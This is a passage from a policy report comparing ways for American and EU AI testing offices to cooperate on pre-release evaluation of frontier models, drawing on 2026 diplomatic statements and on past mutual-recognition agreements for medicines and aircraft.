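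Secrecy would rank higher as an obstacle if hacking were by far the greatest danger, because Europe can't see the American test for it. Secrecy matters much less for biological risks and loss of control, where CAISI and the AI Office could compare unclassified results once a developer agreed and they had settled how to protect the developer's secrets.

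## Possible forms of a joint arrangement

A joint arrangement could range from a shared form for reporting test results to a treaty that creates an international testing body. National leaders discussed both in the autumn of 2026. They paid much less attention to the forms in between, although these are the ones that would let European officials see what an unreleased American model can do.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

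On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched it. The signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Office | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Presidents | Alexander Stubb (Finland), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), William Ruto (Kenya), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
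| Heads of government | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Petteri Orpo (Finland), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
| Foreign ministers | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
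| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen, president |

The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

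The word "mandatory" overstates the demand, which is addressed to companies and concerns their own protocols. The text mentions neither a law nor government testers. EU law already requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, so the Commission could already enforce in Europe most of what von der Leyen was asking for. The international institution would be new, but the leaders only propose to explore it.

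The Dutch government republished the call the next day, by then signed by 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The call therefore lacked the signatures of the United States and Britain, the two governments that regularly test unreleased frontier models.

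### The American response

On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

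Neither man was announcing a new policy. Kratsios had already covered "the rejection of global governance" in his remarks at a summit in India in February, where he led the American delegation, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The refusal still leaves room for cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made at about the same time. CAISI also remains a member of the international testing network. American officials seem to object mainly to an institution with authority over their country's companies. An agreement between CAISI and the AI Office would not create such an institution, so it has better prospects than the speeches suggest.

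### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

Nine governments and nine companies signed a more technical text in Paris on 9 November. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Neither the United States nor the European Commission signed.

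The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that gives them wide discretion to refuse.

Britain wants a broader agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, which makes it a better place to bargain than a meeting of governments that already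 agree. But it normally works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text or block it.

### Six forms compared

| Form | Law or agreement needed | Who gains most | What would most likely defeat it | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods and report formats | None, or a short memorandum | Developers that face several testers, and countries with few testers | Secrecy, for hacking tests | The Paris signatories; the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic |
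| Exchange of results | The developer's consent, plus a confidentiality arrangement if the EU sends trade secrets | The AI Office | The Commission's power to fine | The September signatories, but only for serious incidents |
| Division of work by risk | A memorandum and the developer's consent | Both testing offices | Politics, because each side must rely on the other | Von der Leyen, who has called in general terms for joint work on testing |
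| Joint team at one secure site | American permission for foreign access, security clearances and rules for the site | Officials who need to see the evidence themselves | American control over foreign access | Hungary, for EU teams inside companies |
| Mutual recognition | An international agreement and probably a US law | Developers | Politics, and the lack of an American legal duty to recognise | No government, as far as outsiders know |
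| International body | A treaty or another agreement among states | Countries that cannot test models themselves | American refusal | The September signatories, who want UN members to explore it |

### Common methods and report formats

CAISI and the AI Office could agree on a report format without new legislation or access to each other's models. They already share the testing network's guide to automated tests, so the next step could be a one-page summary attached to every result. It would state which version the testers used, how many attempts they made and how much computation they allowed. A European official could then tell whether an American score of zero came from ten attempts or 1,000.

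The idea has support from AI companies. At the Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for common testing standards. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

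Bengio's proposal may be the most useful of these for the United States and the European Union. The White House task force is building its own reporting system, while the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines that are poorly suited to some incidents. If both sides used the same incident definition and reporting form, a developer could send the same report to both on the same day.

The Paris signatories also plan a public repository that could hold benchmarking tools, testing protocols and results. It should probably leave out the test questions, because developers could train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. No part of the classified hacking benchmark could be included.

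A common format for reporting test results does not give anyone access to a model. The AI Office could use the format to share pre-release results only if it had some.

### Exchange of results with the developer's consent

An exchange of results would give the AI Office that evidence sooner than building its own testing programme would. CAISI's agreement with a developer could state that the AI Office will receive the unclassified findings, or the developer could forward them. The AI Office could also send findings to CAISI, under the confidentiality arrangement that the AI Act requires for trade secrets.

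Before a test begins, the developer should have to consent to sharing the results with EU officials. Suppose CAISI tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in two. If developers could decide after seeing the results, they might forward only the eight good reports, and EU officials would not learn about the weaknesses in the other two models.

Consent in advance is harder to obtain because a bad result could help the Commission fine the developer. The Commission could make developers more willing to consent by promising them a set period for repairs before it used a shared finding in a case. That promise would need an exception for urgent dangers, and developers would want to know beforehand what counts as urgent.

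Altman also asked for secure channels where governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. A warning about a jailbreak could go out through such a channel within hours, while a full test report might take weeks to be approved for sharing, so a sensible first agreement would cover warnings and leave test reports until later.

### Division of work by risk

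CAISI and the AI Office could also divide the work. For example, CAISI could test for biological and chemical risks, and the AI Office could test safeguards and loss of control. Each office could then build expertise in its own areas.

Hacking tests would be difficult to divide because the NSA would keep its classified benchmark under any arrangement. The EU would then depend on the United States to assess the risk about which American officials are most secretive. The AI Office would need its own unclassified hacking test or UK AISI's published results.

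Each office would also have to check the other's work. Suppose that 5% of one office's test results are wrong, and the other office repeats 30 of the tests, chosen at random. The chance that it repeats at least one of the faulty tests is:

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

Having the second office repeat a small sample of the tests would usually reveal that something was wrong, if that office noticed the fault. It would not protect against a mistake that both offices make, such as giving the model too little computation.

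### Time for two reviews

The order of the reviews matters almost as much as who carries them out, because it affects how long a model is under review. In September the White House wanted American officials to finish testing before the British began. If the United States and the EU each took 30 days, consecutive reviews would take 60 days in total, while simultaneous reviews followed by a week to compare findings would take 37.

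Suppose that one large developer releases four models in seven weeks. At that rate, the average number of its models under review is the release rate multiplied by the length of a review:

- in sequence: (4 ÷ 49 days) × 60 days ≈ 4.9 models
- in parallel: (4 ÷ 49 days) × 37 days ≈ 3.0 models

About five models from one developer would be under review at any time in the first case, and about three in the second. The calculation assumes that the developer keeps releasing models at this pace, both governments review every model, every review takes the full 30 days and no model waits for a free team. If the seven weeks run from the first release to the fourth, they contain only three intervals between releases, and the averages fall to 3.7 and 2.3.

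Parallel reviews shorten the process without reducing the staff needed. Each office still tests an average of about 2.4 of the developer's models at once, and the week of comparison adds a little work. Dividing the risks between the offices would reduce the load. If each office could cover its half in 15 days, it would test an average of only 1.2 models at once, and the whole review would take 22 days, including the week for comparison.

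Neither government has enough staff to sustain month-long parallel reviews for several developers. They would have to skip minor releases and reserve the full month for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. Parallel review also requires the developer to support two sets of testers at once, which is easier for a large company than a small one.

### A joint team at one secure site

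A joint team would examine one version of the model in one place, such as the developer's offices or a government laboratory. The testers could settle many disagreements by reading the same transcripts, and the developer would have only one site to protect. METR's staff at Anthropic already work in a similar way, although they are not government officials.

Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies is the closest thing to a political plan for a joint arrangement, but the teams would have to include American testers too. They would also need written permission under American export rules, and that permission should last for at least one full round of tests.

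The team could start with unclassified tests to avoid a long wait for security clearances. It could add the classified benchmark later, under rules like those for launching Galileo satellites.

Joint teams can test a model together without reaching a joint verdict. The United States and the European Union could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a 12% rate of harmful actions is tolerable. The teams' reports should present measurements separately from judgements, so that each government can use the measurements without adopting the judgements.

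### Mutual recognition: the example of medicines

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test or inspection in place of its own. Governments have done this in aviation and medicine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that both fields had earned public trust because governments held manufacturers to account, though he did not propose mutual recognition for AI (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

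In 1998 the United States and the EU first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They gave themselves three years to establish that their inspectors were equally good, but did not finish. That part of the agreement went unused for more than a decade. In 2012 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. The two sides began again in 2014 and reached a revised agreement in 2017.

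The regulators built trust by observing each other's work. EU countries already audited each other's inspectorates, and the FDA sent staff to observe those audits. It then assessed each national authority separately, recognising eight in November 2017 and all 28 by July 2019. This was 21 years after the original agreement and five years after the new start. In 2017 the FDA and the Commission also arranged to exchange full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

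Under the agreement, each side can still inspect a factory itself, and each still decides separately whether to approve a medicine. The agreement also initially left out human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. An AI agreement could similarly cover testing and leave the release decision to each government, and it could begin with tests for a single risk.

### The example of aircraft

The United States and the EU signed an agreement on aircraft safety in 2008 that took effect in 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home region examines a new design in full. The other authority then "validates" the result, concentrating on new or unusual features and accepting much of the rest. The two sides could agree on this because American and European officials had worked on each other's aircraft for decades and had made their technical rules more alike.

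That trust failed in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. European regulators grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before US regulators did. Investigators found that the US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood a flight-control system that contributed to both crashes. The Europeans carried out their own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the Americans.

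The agreement survived, partly because it had never required the Europeans to accept an American decision without question. A testing agreement for AI should leave each side the same freedom to question the other's decisions, since governments also rely heavily on what AI developers tell them.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

The United States and the European Union agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories when the written manufacturing standards their inspectors used were already close. Governments have no comparable standard for frontier models. A factory inspection may also stay useful for years, while a developer can change a model within weeks.

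The United States and the EU both make medicines and aircraft, so exporters on each side stood to save money from mutual recognition. But nearly all the frontier models that the EU's AI Office would want to test before release are American. Mutual recognition would therefore mostly mean that the EU accepted American tests, and the United States would gain little in return except easier launches for its companies.

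The legal positions differ too. The FDA and European regulators could each require an inspection, so each had a requirement it could waive. The United States does not require government testing of AI models. The EU requires developers to test their models but does not require an official test before release. Congress would have to pass a law before CAISI could accept a European test in place of a mandatory American one. The EU Council would have to authorise negotiations and conclude the agreement. The AI Act allows for agreements with other countries on the bodies that check high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but has no matching provision for general-purpose models.

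A one-sided arrangement would be easier. The AI Office could publish the conditions under which it would accept a CAISI or UK AISI test as an outside evaluation under the Code of Practice. The Paris signatories allowed for something like this when they promised to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Developers would not have to repeat a test, and the AI Office could withdraw its acceptance if the foreign tests proved poor.

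The second attempt at recognition for medicines took five years. Even at that speed, full recognition that began now would not be complete until the end of 2031, which is too slow to be the main answer for models that arrive every few weeks. The observed audits could begin much sooner. AI Office and CAISI staff could watch each other test an open-weight model without exposing any developer's secrets.

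### An international body

An international body could help countries that have no serious testing institute and no influence over American developers. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the need for AI rules with the early days of atomic energy. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, so a treaty can be quicker than the agreement on medicines was. But the United States, which proposed the atomic agency, opposes an international body for AI.

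A joint body without the United States could still set standards, train testers and compare published results, but it would have no reliable way to examine American models before release. The EU could not simply lend it the AI Office's powers, because the AI Act restricts what the Commission may pass on. It is also unclear whether those powers cover unreleased models.

China is also doubtful. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, and argued for open-source models. Beijing might see a US and EU arrangement as such a clique, and the arrangement would not cover unreleased Chinese models. An international body could in principle cover Chinese developers, which is the strongest reason to want one.

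Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with systems that let states assess what frontier models can do. Biology would be a sensible place to start because SecureBio already works on it for both the United States and the EU, and no government wants terrorists to have a model that can help them make a pathogen.
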